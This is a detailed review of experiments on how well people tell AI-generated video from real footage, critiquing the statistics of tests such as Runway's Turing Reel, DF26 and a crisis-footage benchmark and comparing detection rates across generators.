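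The mistakes ran in both directions. Viewers took about 36% of the generated clips for real and called about 31% of the real clips generated, which gives a d-prime of about 0.85. (A figure caption in the paper has the larger share of errors on the real clips, but on either reading people got about a third of each kind wrong.)

These figures are for overall detection. Of the 40 participants, 25 said they had looked for things that broke the laws of physics or didn't stay stable, which would include temporal inconsistencies. The other 15 described a general impression, with comments such as "Everything looks too perfect".

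*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by a team that included three of the same researchers. Another 40 people, who knew that some of the clips were generated, watched each one twice before judging it. All the clips showed physics demonstrations, and the generated ones again came from Veo 3.1. Accuracy was 78.4%. The increase from 70.8% may be due to the second viewing, but the participants and many of the clips were different, and no group in the follow-up watched only once.

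In one of the follow-up's examples, juice pours from a dispenser into a glass, but the level of the liquid doesn't change. On the first viewing, people's eyes followed the stream, much as a program that predicts which movements draw attention had predicted. On the second, they looked more at the level of the liquid. All of them had known from the start that they were looking for fakes, so a warning alone didn't stop the most obvious movement from capturing their attention at first.

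The two studies reached different results on whether people look at real and generated clips differently. In the first, eye movements depended on whether viewers believed a clip was real, and hardly at all on whether it was. In the follow-up, people made shorter eye movements over generated clips, by 17% on the second viewing, and returned more consistently to the same places. Shi and colleagues suggest that generated scenes have less in them worth looking at again. The first study mixed physics clips with stock footage and allowed only one viewing, so a difference may have existed but been too small to detect.

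### What searching costs in doubt about real footage

A 31% false-alarm rate is high for anyone who has to decide whether news footage is genuine. It also fits the result from the Tom Cruise clips. Someone who wrongly flags 31% of real clips, with each mistake independent of the others, would flag at least one of four real clips about 77% of the time, and 78% of the warned group did. The match is partly luck, because the two experiments used different fakes and instructions, but both suggest that people looking for fakes reject a lot of real video.

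The warning accounts for only part of that doubt. A third of the people who watched five real clips of Tom Cruise with no warning saw something odd, and about 40% of those who watched the untouched talk on viruses weren't sure whether someone had altered it. To measure how much a warning adds, researchers would need to show only real clips to a warned group and an unwarned group, and ask both the same question.

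Earlier experiments suggest that warnings can make people distrust real videos as well as fake ones. Lewis and colleagues describe 2022 work by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow in which a general warning that deepfakes exist made people disbelieve the clips that followed, whether real or fake. Research on written news found the same side effect, and warnings about specific items caused less of it than general ones.

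Exposure can have a similar effect without any attempt to deceive. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) at MIT had 100 people watch videos in two phases. One group began with AI-generated videos that the researchers clearly disclosed as such, and the other with videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. The group that had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic and less confidence in its own judgements. These are measures of how people felt, and a viewer can feel less sure and still give the right answer. But the result matters for moderators and fact-checkers, who may see dozens of generated clips in a shift before a real one. Even labelling every generated clip correctly might not stop them from doubting the real ones.

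In all three experiments by Wegmann and colleagues, viewers who thought a video had been altered found it less credible, and the link was strongest in the experiment with synthetic faces and voices. False alarms can therefore harm speakers in genuine recordings by making them seem less credible. By contrast, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), a fake video still influenced people who believed a warning that it was fake.

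Telling reviewers to search for errors therefore seems to have two effects. They look beyond the main event, to places where a stick might double or a water level might fail to rise, and they call a clip fake on weaker evidence. Only the first effect is useful. Asking reviewers to follow each object through the clip and name what changed might widen their search more, and make them less quick to call clips fake, than telling them only that some clips are fake. Research on specific warnings points that way, but none of these experiments compared the two instructions on video.

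## Tests of telling generated video from real footage

In each eye-tracking experiment, 40 people watched clips and said whether each one was real or generated. Other groups have run the same task on a larger scale. In tests from 2025 and 2026, average accuracy ranges from 52%, hardly better than guessing, to 88%. All these tests measure overall detection, so none of the scores below measures how often people notice temporal inconsistencies.

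The largest test is *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026 by Runway, which sells a video generator. In it, 1,043 people each judged ten real and ten generated clips. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults on everyday scenes related to health, the environment and entertainment. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared three ways of making a clip. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used clips processed to resemble video reposted on social media. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), first called Video Reality Test, used close-up videos that people watch for soothing sounds such as tapping and cutting. The least ambitious test is a student poster from Maastricht University, *Seeing is no longer Believing* (Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues).

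| Test | Viewers | Clips each | Clip length | Sound | Generators | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 1,043 | 20 | 5 s | not stated | Gen-4.5 | 56.1% | 42.0% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 18 | short, looped | none | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 61.5% | 36.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 36 | 8–12 s | none | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 57% | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | 225 | 22 | not stated | none | Wan 2.2, LTX-2 and others | 44.5% | 33.1% |
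| Wang and colleagues | 10 | not stated | 3 s to over 20 s | where available | Veo 3.1 Fast, Wan 2.2, Open-Sora 2, HunyuanVideo | 81–91% correct overall | – |
| Sprenger and colleagues | 109 | 20 | not stated | none | Veo, Sora | 52% correct overall | – |

In the four tests that report both hit and false-alarm rates, d-prime ranges from about 0.3 (Liu and colleagues) to 0.66 (Xue and colleagues). The first eye-tracking study reached about 0.85. All are well below the 1.28 of the hypothetical reviewer A, who caught half the fakes and wrongly flagged a tenth of the real clips.

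### What Runway's pass mark measures

Runway announced that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell its clips from real video. Participants counted as able to tell if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, which someone guessing would do about 2% of the time. Ninety-nine participants (9.5%) reached that score.

A score of 15 is decent evidence that a particular person wasn't guessing. A score of 13 or 14 is not evidence that the person was, because 20 clips are too few to separate modest ability from luck. If a viewer judges each clip correctly with probability p, the chance of passing is the sum, for k from 15 to 20, of

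C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k clips the viewer gets right. The results look like this:

| Viewer's true accuracy | Chance of 15 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 57.1% (the average in Runway's test) | 8% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |

If all 1,043 viewers had the same 57.1% accuracy, about 83 of them would have passed, and 99 did. The extra 16 could mean that some people are a little better than others, but the 90% figure mostly follows from the average accuracy and the length of the test. A viewer who can judge 70% of clips correctly would more often than not be counted among the people who "could not".

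The percentage would also change if Runway made the test longer. With 100 clips, the lowest score that meets the same statistical standard is 59. Nearly 40% of viewers with 57.1% accuracy would reach it, so the headline would be that about 60% of people can't tell generated video from real footage, even though the viewers and the generator were the same.

The test does show that viewers as a group could tell generated clips from real ones slightly better than chance. They were right in 57.1% of nearly 21,000 judgements, which is too far above 50% to be luck. That is an average of 11.4 clips out of 20, when guessing would have given them ten. Runway's practical conclusion, that ordinary viewers are a poor safeguard, is therefore much better supported than its headline.

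Viewers were about as accurate on real clips (58.0%) as on generated ones (56.1%), which means that they didn't lean much towards either answer. Runway also infers that they had no systematic strategy, but that doesn't follow, because someone who identified every clip correctly would score equally on both too.

Runway has an interest in showing that people can't tell its output from real footage. It picked the source footage, and it describes the participants as a random sample without saying what population they came from. But it generated each clip once and kept whatever came out, which tests a generator more fairly than picking the best of several attempts.

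### Luck and confidence

Ranking viewers on a short test has the same problem. Xue and colleagues showed each person 18 clips, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points. If everyone had had the average accuracy of 62.5%, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11.4 points. Chance therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance in the scores.

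Xue and colleagues sorted viewers into four groups by score. The bottom group got 45% right but had expected to get 59%, and the top group got 82% right but had expected only 64%. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able people overrate themselves most. But if all viewers were equally able and their scores differed only by luck, the bottom quarter would still score about 48% and the top quarter about 77%. The results would look much the same even if nearly everyone in such a group had a sensible estimate of their own ability.

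How people ranked themselves is better evidence of overconfidence. Asked where they would stand among 100 American adults, they placed themselves 63rd from the bottom on average, though the true average has to be about 50th. Their predictions of their own scores were almost exactly right (61.9% against 62.5%), so people seem to know that the task is hard but think it is harder for others. Viewers who were surer of their answers than their accuracy justified also tended to call clips human-made. That association is modest, and the study can't show which way any effect runs.

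Viewers who said they knew more about AI or used it more did somewhat better, and older viewers did worse. In the Tom Cruise experiment, though, older people did slightly better. Neither study gives good reason to choose reviewers by age.

The 62.5% average depends in part on which clips the researchers chose. They started with 58 candidates screened for realism, then selected 42 after estimating each clip's difficulty in a pilot test with 100 people. That's sensible for a study of confidence, where very easy clips would be useless, but the average doesn't estimate how often people would recognise a typical clip from Sora 2 or Veo 3 as AI-generated.

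### Generation method and model

Sarfraz and colleagues report that viewers recognised 79% of image-to-video clips as generated, but only 43% of text-to-video clips. Viewers recognised 49% of clips made by outpainting, in which a model extends a real video beyond the edges of its frame.

Each technique, however, used a different model. Google's Veo 3 made the text-to-video clips, Lightricks' LTX Video the image-to-video clips, and Alibaba's Wan VACE the outpainted ones. LTX Video is built for speed, while Veo 3 is a commercial system that was among the best available in 2025. The gap between techniques could therefore come entirely from the models.

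Other tests suggest that much of it does. Runway also tested image-to-video clips, made with its own newer model, and viewers caught only 56.1% of them. In the first eye-tracking study, described in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), Veo 3.1 also worked from pictures, and viewers caught about 64% of its clips. If turning a picture into a video left an unmistakable trace, those figures should be closer to 79%. The 43% score for Veo 3 is not fixed either. In the test by Xue and colleagues, viewers caught 61.5% of the clips from three generators, one of which was Veo 3.

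Another weakness is the small number of clips. The 87 viewers made 522 judgements about each technique, but these covered only six clips, two for each of three themes. The figures, though precise for those clips, are therefore weak evidence about any others. Five designers had also made several candidates for each clip and kept the best, so the results partly reflect their taste.

It is also unclear whether outpainted clips should count as generated, because the middle of the picture is real footage and a viewer who answers "real" is partly right. When these clips are excluded, the hit rate on fully generated clips is 61%, about the same as in the larger US test.

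Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues were slightly more likely to call a clip real than generated. They called 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones generated, which comes to between 46% and 47% of all the clips, when half of them were. Sarfraz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that viewers had a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic. That bias appeared only in the nature theme, where viewers accepted about 48% of the real clips as real.

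### Subject matter and the choice of real footage

Accuracy varies as much within tests as between them. In Runway's test, it was between 58% and 65% for faces, hands and human actions, but between 45% and 47% for animals and architecture. In the Maastricht students' test, it ranged from 48% to 62% across four subjects. People have far more experience of how hands and faces move than of how animals do, which may be enough to explain Runway's pattern.

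Runway says that with animals and architecture, people were more likely to mistake generated clips for real ones than the reverse. A habit of answering "real" would not by itself explain a score below 50%. If half the clips in each category were real, that habit would leave accuracy at 50%, because every generated clip viewers missed would be offset by a real clip they accepted. To score lower, viewers must have judged real clips to be generated more often than they did the generated ones, so something about the real footage must have looked less natural to them.

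The real footage in that test came from Filmpac, a stock library. Stock clips are usually well lit, smoothly shot and tidy, with attractive subjects, and many people now associate that look with AI. A test that uses stock footage as its real clips is therefore likely to produce more false alarms than one that uses shaky phone videos. The results in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* fit this idea, since people did better on physics demonstrations than on professional footage, but the two kinds of clips also differed in subject matter.

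Matching generated clips to real ones also makes the fakes harder to spot. When a generator starts from a frame of the real clip, as in Runway's test, both versions have the same setting, light and subject, so an unlikely subject no longer gives the fake away. Xue and colleagues matched their clips by topic and scene, which leaves more differences for a viewer to use. Many generated videos online show things that nobody has filmed, and the best clue to those may be that the event is implausible. None of these tests measures how well viewers use that clue.

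### Reposted and edited clips

A reviewer usually sees a clip after several people have saved and reposted it, and each repost can blur fine detail. Liu and colleagues imitated this by compressing clips repeatedly. They also processed the real and fake clips to remove superficial differences that might reveal which were fake. Their viewers, 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, correctly identified 44.5% of the fakes and 66.9% of the real clips.

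Viewers gave the right answer 54.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues observe that someone who labelled every clip fake would have done about as well, because 12 of the 22 clips were fake. This comparison slightly understates the viewers' ability, which was small but not zero. Their balanced accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 50% for someone who calls everything fake.

Nobody watched the unprocessed versions, so the experiment can't show how much the processing lowered the score. The choice of clips must also have lowered it. Much of the real footage in the collection shows crime, disasters, surveillance and war, and such footage is often murky and chaotic even before processing.

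Some of the fakes were also not strictly generated video. One was real footage with altered lighting, and the undergraduates caught it 57% of the time. Three were real videos that a model had continued, and the undergraduates caught those only 29% of the time. Small errors can build up in extended video, so it ought to be a good place to find temporal inconsistencies, but it was the undergraduates' worst category. Three clips can't support a general claim, though, and Liu and colleagues treat the results by category as only indicative.

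The specialists caught only a third of the fakes, against 45.5% for the undergraduates, but accepted about 75% of the real clips, against 66%. So they were more reluctant to call a clip fake, and were about as good as the undergraduates, or slightly worse, at telling fake from real. Only 13 specialists took part, and their expertise was in AI, which isn't the same as experience in checking video.

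Three of the real clips had camera faults that can resemble generation errors, such as a lens that keeps losing focus. Undergraduates judged these clips real about 65% of the time, compared with 67% for the other real clips. In this tiny sample, the faults didn't make them much more suspicious, which is mildly encouraging for people who worry about false accusations.

### One clip or two

Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Synthetic?*, report that their 36 observers reliably identified synthetic content. Their test and Runway's differ in format and in how "reliably" is defined, so the seemingly opposite findings do not necessarily conflict.

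Klein and colleagues used a two-interval forced choice task, in which an observer sees two clips one after the other, knows that one is synthetic, and has to say which. Each answer labels one clip synthetic and the other real, so there are no separate hit and false-alarm rates. A general tendency to suspect that clips are synthetic hardly affects the score, because the observer can't choose both.

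This format also gives a higher score for the same ability. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, and for a viewer who favours neither answer,

accuracy on single clips = Φ(d-prime / 2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d-prime / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of the function z: it turns a distance on the bell curve back into a share. A d-prime of 0.66, the average for Xue and colleagues, gives 63% on single clips and 68% on pairs. The viewer is no better in the second case. Comparing two clips simply gives them more information than one does.

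Five points isn't enough to turn near-chance accuracy into easy recognition. The rest of the disagreement is largely about the word "reliably." A group is reliably above chance if its average is too high to be luck, and by that standard Runway's viewers were reliable too. But Runway applied the word to each person separately, and required a score of 75% on a short test.

Runway writes in its introduction that it showed people two videos from the same frame, one real and one generated. In its method section, it describes showing 20 clips in random order, each judged real or generated. These are single-clip results, so they are closer to a reviewer's job than the introduction suggests, because a newsroom checking an anonymous clip of a flood doesn't have a second video to compare it with or know that exactly one of the two is real.

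### Sound

Most of these tests used silent clips. Xue and colleagues removed the sound because some of their generators didn't produce any, and leaving it on the other clips would have given the silent ones away. Viewers therefore couldn't notice a voice that didn't match the lips or a splash that came too late, as people scrolling through videos often can.

Klein and colleagues varied what observers could see and hear, and found that accuracy was highest when visual cues were available and lowest when observers had only sound. They had also sorted the audio problems into types, but the type didn't predict how well people did. An older study by Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), *As Good As A Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people on images, video, audio, and video with sound, and found that detection was close to chance.

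The test by Wang and colleagues included sound where it was available and has by far the highest scores. People were right 81% of the time on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, 86% on those from Wan 2.2, and 91% on those from Open-Sora 2 and HunyuanVideo. The test doesn't show whether sound helped people, because no group watched the same clips in silence. AI models that judged the clips gained about five percentage points when they had the audio as well, which Wang and colleagues attributed to sounds that didn't fit the action.

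The subject of the videos may explain more. They show a knife, a hand and a tomato in extreme close-up, with little else to look at, and people watch them to see how a material responds to what someone does to it. In one example, made with Sora 2, the tomato keeps its original shape after the knife has sliced it. This temporal inconsistency is in the middle of the frame, where viewers are looking. In the laboratory work on film, people missed changes of this kind most easily when something else drew their attention, and these videos contain little that would.

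There is also reason to be careful with these scores, because only ten people took part and some of them do research on video generation. All four accuracy figures are multiples of one eightieth, which is consistent with the group making 80 judgements per generator in total. If so, the difference between 81% and 91% is eight answers.

The figures are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues say that they used equal numbers of real and generated clips, and they report an F1 score, a single number that rewards catching fakes and penalises false alarms. They give an F1 of 64% for Veo 3.1 Fast, but with an even split and 81% accuracy, it can't be lower than about 77%. Either the split was uneven or one of the scores is wrong, so nobody can work out a hit rate from them. People probably did find these clips fairly easy to identify, though the exact percentages may be wrong.

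### Clip length and viewing time

A typical clip in these tests lasts about five seconds, which is too short for some of the temporal inconsistencies that generators are most prone to. A coat has little time to change shade slowly, and a character has hardly any time to leave the scene and return.

Longer clips should help viewers in one way, because there is more time for errors to appear. As an illustration, if each five-second stretch had a 20% chance of containing an error the viewer would notice, a five-second clip would show one 20% of the time and a 20-second clip 59% of the time. The real relationship could be steeper, since errors build up, or flatter, since people are bad at noticing slow change and may stop paying close attention.

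The tests in the table can't settle whether clip length affects people's scores, because the tests with longer clips also had other generators, subjects and viewers. Comparisons by length can be misleading even within a single collection of clips, as in *MOZAIC* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects fake audio and video. On one task, every program seemed to do between five and eight percentage points better with six-second clips than with three-second ones. But one generator, whose clips the programs almost never classified correctly, appeared only among the three-second clips. When the researchers left it out, the average gain shrank to 0.1 points. Anyone who compares people's scores on short and long clips has to check for the same problem.

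Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davodi, Barrington, Farid and Cooper as evidence that people's accuracy varies with the length of a video, but don't say by how much or in which direction.

The tests had different rules for viewing time, which can exceed clip length because people can rewatch a clip. Runway allowed up to ten seconds for a five-second clip. Xue and colleagues looped the clip with no way to pause it, and Sarfraz and colleagues allowed unlimited replays.

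People are better at recognizing AI-generated still images when they have more time to look. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), viewers who had one second per image did worse than guessing on 43% of the AI-generated images. That share fell to 30% with five seconds, 25% with ten and 17% with 20, but unlimited time didn't reduce it further. Someone who watches a video without pausing sees each frame for only a fraction of a second, so they probably notice errors in single frames less well than errors in photographs.

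### Still frames and moving clips

None of these tests compared people who saw a paused frame with people who saw the moving clip, so they can't show how much of viewers' success comes from temporal inconsistencies. In the eye-tracking part of the study by Klein and colleagues, unnatural body movement attracted more attention than faults in texture. Viewers can only judge movement over time, so this hints that temporal inconsistencies help them. But people may not base their judgments on what they look at, and a body in an impossible pose would also look wrong in a photograph.

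Image-to-video tests come closest to isolating the effect of time, because the starting frame is real and any clue in Runway's clips must appear after it. But that clue can be visible in a single later frame, without being a temporal inconsistency. If a hand that looks normal at the start grows a sixth finger in the third second, a viewer who saw only that moment would know something was wrong.

Sarfraz and colleagues told viewers to look at the edges of objects and at two cues that concern time, how continuous the motion was and how consistently the clip was rendered. Their viewers did no better than those in the larger US test, but the two tests used different clips, which makes it hard to tell whether the instructions helped.

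A cleaner experiment would show three groups of viewers the same real and generated scenes. The first group would see a single frame from each clip, the second a sheet of frames in order, and the third the clip itself. The difference in d-prime between the first two groups would measure how much comparing moments helps, and the difference between the last two would measure how much motion adds. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers caught 60.3% of generated clips and could open a sheet of 16 still frames beside each video. But the sheet was optional for everyone, so their scores don't show whether the frames or the motion helped.

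## How detection changes as generators improve

Each of the tests described so far used a few generators from one period, so none can show whether people are getting worse at spotting generated video. The older studies differ too much for comparisons between years to work. Tests that mix older and newer kinds of fake in one session are more useful, but they are rare, and the available evidence conflicts on which generators' videos are hardest to spot. These tests also measure overall detection, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that people are missing more temporal inconsistencies.

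### Results from the face-swap era

Early research on fake video mostly used face swaps and similar edits to real footage. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% across images, sound, text and video, and 57.3% for video alone.

The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on video runs from 47.8% to 66.6%. Because it includes 50%, Diel and colleagues conclude that detection wasn't significantly above chance. That doesn't show that people were guessing, since the interval also includes accuracy of nearly two in three. The interval is probably so wide because the 26 pooled results for video vary widely.

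When Diel and colleagues pooled odds ratios instead, the result corresponded to 39% accuracy, well below chance, and the pooled d-prime didn't differ significantly from zero. So the same research puts people slightly above chance, below it or level with it, depending on the measure. One possible reason is that people tend to accept what they see as real, so they are less accurate on fakes alone than on fakes and real items together.

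In a study published in *Communications of the ACM*, Cooke and colleagues asked participants to judge images, sound and video in a format that resembled a news feed. Participants were right 51.2% of the time overall. They correctly judged about 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. These results give a false-alarm rate of 35.4% and a d-prime of about 0.09, which is very close to guessing.

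Other studies of video and sound had found higher accuracy, which Cooke and colleagues suggest was because their conditions were easier. Some gave people unlimited time or immediate feedback, told them what share of the items was fake, or let them choose between a real item and a fake one. In Cooke and colleagues' study, thirty of the clips appeared both with and without sound, and people judged them correctly 55.9% of the time with sound and 50.7% without.

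In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found better detection. They showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second clips of people talking to the camera, half of them altered, mostly by face-swapping. The students recognised 50% of the fakes and 75% of the real clips, for an average accuracy of 63% and a d-prime of about 0.67.

In a separate experiment with still photographs, 2,203 students did no better than guessing, flagging 31% of the AI-made faces and 33% of the real ones as fake. The two experiments differed in more than movement, so comparing them doesn't show that movement helped the viewers of the videos. An AI model had created the fake faces in the photographs from scratch, and the researchers had discarded the ones with visible flaws, whereas the videos were edited recordings.

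### Why results from different years don't line up

The study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues came out in January 2026, but its clips came from a collection released in 2020 for a deepfake detection contest. A chart of accuracy by publication year would place those face swaps beside clips from Veo 3.1. Sorting by the age of the clips would suggest, oddly, that fakes became easier to spot during the years when generators improved most. Viewers had a d-prime of 0.67 on the 2020 face swaps and about 0.85 on the Veo 3.1 clips in the first eye-tracking study.

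The clips that researchers pick can affect detection scores more than the passage of time. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues describe a study by Korshunov and Marcel that sorted face-swap videos by difficulty beforehand. Participants caught 71% of the easy ones and 25% of the very difficult ones. A researcher who used mostly easy clips one year and difficult ones the next would see detection rates fall sharply even if the technology hadn't changed.

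Hit rates also depend on how readily people say "fake". Runway's viewers had a higher hit rate than the students in the face-swap test, but they also called far more of the real clips fake. Their d-prime was about 0.36, roughly half the students'.

Finally, the viewers differ between studies. Cooke and colleagues found that older people were less accurate, although age explained only about 4% of the variation between participants. Many of the newer tests use students, so they may slightly overstate how well the general public would do.

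### Older and newer kinds of fake in one test

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by mixing three collections of clips in each session. Volunteers, mostly from technical universities, watched 30 silent clips of up to five seconds and called each one real or fake. Each collection supplied five real clips and five fakes. The viewers didn't know how many clips were fake or that there were several collections, and they could replay each clip up to ten times. The researchers collected 232 sessions from an estimated 118 people.

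Each video in the new collection shows one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Seven generators made the fakes. The two comparison collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, contain an older kind of fake, in which software swaps a face, changes its lip movements or animates it.

| Collection | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New generated clips | 52.6% | 24.0% | 64.3% | 0.77 |
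| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 75.0% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 71.3% | 1.13 |

The false-alarm rates are nearly equal, as expected when the same people judge all three collections in random order. The gap in hit rates therefore comes from differences between the fakes, not from how suspicious the viewers were. The fully generated clips were clearly harder to spot.

The volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' study caught 52.6% of the generated clips and called only 24% of the real ones fake. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been about the same, so a hit rate near 50% would be chance only if they had also called about half of the real clips fake. Their d-prime of 0.77 is also higher than the students' 0.67 on the 2020 face swaps. Shykula and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the 52.6% as near chance and subtitle their paper *We Cannot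 Tell Fake From Real Anymore*.

The 52.6% figure also doesn't match the paper's supplement, where the counts for each generator add up to 588 correct answers out of 1,151, or 51.1%. Adding the counts the same way reproduces the published figures for the other two collections. Weighting the generators equally doesn't explain the difference, since that gives 54.2%. With 51.1%, d-prime would be 0.73 instead of 0.77, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

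"Near chance" is accurate for one generator in the test. When Lightricks' LTX 2.3 started from the first frame of a real clip, viewers flagged 25.2% of its clips as fake, about the same as the 24.0% of real clips they flagged. Shykula and colleagues make this comparison in their supplement. The 25.2% figure is based on 107 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. At 34%, viewers would have a little ability to tell the clips apart.

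### Newer and higher-rated models aren't always harder to spot

The results for individual generators don't show steady improvement. The ratings in this table are Elo scores that the company Artificial Analysis calculated in August 2026. A higher score means that people more often prefer the model's clips to those of competing models. The first four models are closed, meaning they run only on a company's own service. The other three are open, so anyone can download them.

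| Generator | Elo | Hit rate, text-to-video | Hit rate, image-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 (closed) | 1,221 | 76.5% | – |
| Veo 3.1 (closed) | 1,213 | 47.5% | – |
| Kling 3.0 (closed) | 1,212 | 58.5% | – |
| Wan 2.6 (closed) | 1,185 | 75.2% | – |
| LTX 2.3 (open) | 1,120 | 45.4% | 25.2% |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | 1,106 | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 1,016 | 42.7% | 46.0% |

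Viewers recognised clips from the highest-rated model as fake most often and, in text-to-video, clips from the lowest-rated model least often. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer a Grok clip to a HunyuanVideo clip about three times in four, yet the Grok clips were much easier to recognise as fake. Each detection rate is based on only 96 to 132 answers, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between Grok and HunyuanVideo is 34 points.

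Alibaba released Wan 2.2 in July 2025 and Wan 2.6 in December. The later model has a higher rating, but viewers detected 75.2% of its clips, compared with 52.1% of the earlier model's text-to-video clips.

Some of the face-swap methods also fooled people more often than the new generators did. Viewers caught 41.7% of the clips made with a method called HifiFace and 43.5% of those made with InSwapper. They caught 47.6% of the fakes that CelebDF++ took from a collection published in 2020. The average for CelebDF++ is high partly because it includes methods that viewers found very easy, such as HyperReenact, where they caught 33 of 34 clips. With a different mix of methods, the older kinds of fake could have looked as hard to spot as the new ones. The gap between the collections therefore shows that videos from these seven generators were harder to spot than that particular mix, but it doesn't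 establish a trend over time.

*SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) found that raters preferred its collection of clips from recent open models to each of nine other collections of generated video in 71% to 77% of paired comparisons. Several of the nine contain clips from an earlier type of model that could produce at most about two seconds of video at a time. Clips have clearly become more appealing, but these preferences don't measure realism, because the raters were comparing clips with each other and not deciding which ones were fake. A rater may prefer a clip that looks like an advertisement, but that look could make it less convincing as a webcam recording.

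Better generators don't always make detection harder for software either. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that detectors often did better as some measures of a generator's quality rose.

### Crisis footage reverses the ranking

In the test by Shykula and colleagues, viewers caught 64.9% of clips from closed models and 40.7% of those from open models. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* reports the opposite from a larger test on its benchmark, RA-Bench, which uses footage of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. Nine generators received the first frame of each real clip and a description of it, and continued the scene for two to eight seconds.

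Twenty students then judged 17,850 silent clips as real, generated or uncertain, with three students judging each clip. They called 22.8% of the real clips generated, close to the 24.0% in the other test. The table gives the share of each model's clips that the students called generated, along with an automated score for how steady the main subject looks from frame to frame.

| Generator | Hit rate | Subject consistency (out of 100) |
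|---|---|---|
| OmniWeaving (open) | 75.8% | 87.5 |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | 67.5% | 88.1 |
| Wan 2.2 Lightning (open) | 66.6% | 89.9 |
| LTX (open) | 64.6% | 86.0 |
| Hailuo (closed) | 63.0% | 89.6 |
| Runway (closed) | 59.7% | 88.9 |
| HappyHorse (closed) | 55.9% | 88.4 |
| Kling (closed) | 45.1% | 90.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 (closed) | 40.7% | 88.5 |

The average detection rate is 68.6% for the open models and 52.9% for the closed ones. Using the same false-alarm rate for all generators, d-prime is about 1.2 for open models, 0.8 for closed ones and 0.5 for Seedance 2.0. Viewers therefore did better than chance even on Seedance 2.0, the hardest generator in this test.

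The best reviewer caught 87.5% of generated clips and the worst 18.8%, partly because some reviewers were much more willing than others to call a clip fake. But all 20 caught a larger share of the clips from open models than of the others, by a median of 15.7 percentage points, and leaving out any single reviewer doesn't change the order of the nine generators. The comparison between generators is therefore much more reliable than any one hit rate, which depends heavily on the reviewer.

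Each reviewer judged about 2,700 clips, roughly nine in ten of them generated, which is far from normal viewing. Most scenes had ten versions, which needed 30 judgements in total from 20 reviewers, so some must have seen the same opening frame more than once. Anyone who remembered it would have known that at least one version was fake. This could have raised the hit rates for every generator, but it wouldn't explain why closed models did better than open ones.

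The consistency scores are the closest either test comes to measuring temporal inconsistencies. Across the nine generators, steadier subjects are only loosely associated with lower hit rates (a rank correlation of about −0.45), and with so few generators this could easily be chance. Kling has the steadiest subjects and the second-lowest hit rate, which fits the idea that reviewers notice when things change from frame to frame. But Wan 2.2 Lightning is nearly as steady, and reviewers caught two thirds of its clips, while Seedance 2.0, the hardest to spot, is in the middle of the consistency range. The scores also don't measure physical errors, such as a ball passing through a hole that is too small for it.

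Overall quality scores are an even weaker guide to how hard a model's clips are to spot. LTX and Seedance 2.0 have the same combined score of 83.7, but reviewers caught 64.6% of the clips from LTX and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the developers' own assessment, ranks the model first or joint first for visual aesthetics in 28 of 30 categories, in a comparison that includes Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1. That high rating fits the low detection rate, but the ratings for Grok Imagine show the opposite pattern.

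### Why the two tests disagree

The main explanation is probably the subject of the clips. Both tests include Wan 2.2 with a real starting picture. Viewers caught 33.6% of its clips of people talking and 67.5% of its crisis scenes, with almost the same false-alarm rate. The gap was larger for LTX, at 25.2% against 64.6%, although the two teams may have used different versions of it. These gaps are much bigger than most of the differences between generators within either test.

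A five-second clip of a seated person talking in front of a fixed camera gives a model few chances to make mistakes. A flood or a street battle has many moving objects that hide one another, and generators have trouble keeping such objects consistent. Open models may be good enough for the first kind of scene and still have trouble with the second, while the best closed models do better on both. This would explain why the closed models had the advantage on crisis footage, but not why they did so badly on people talking.

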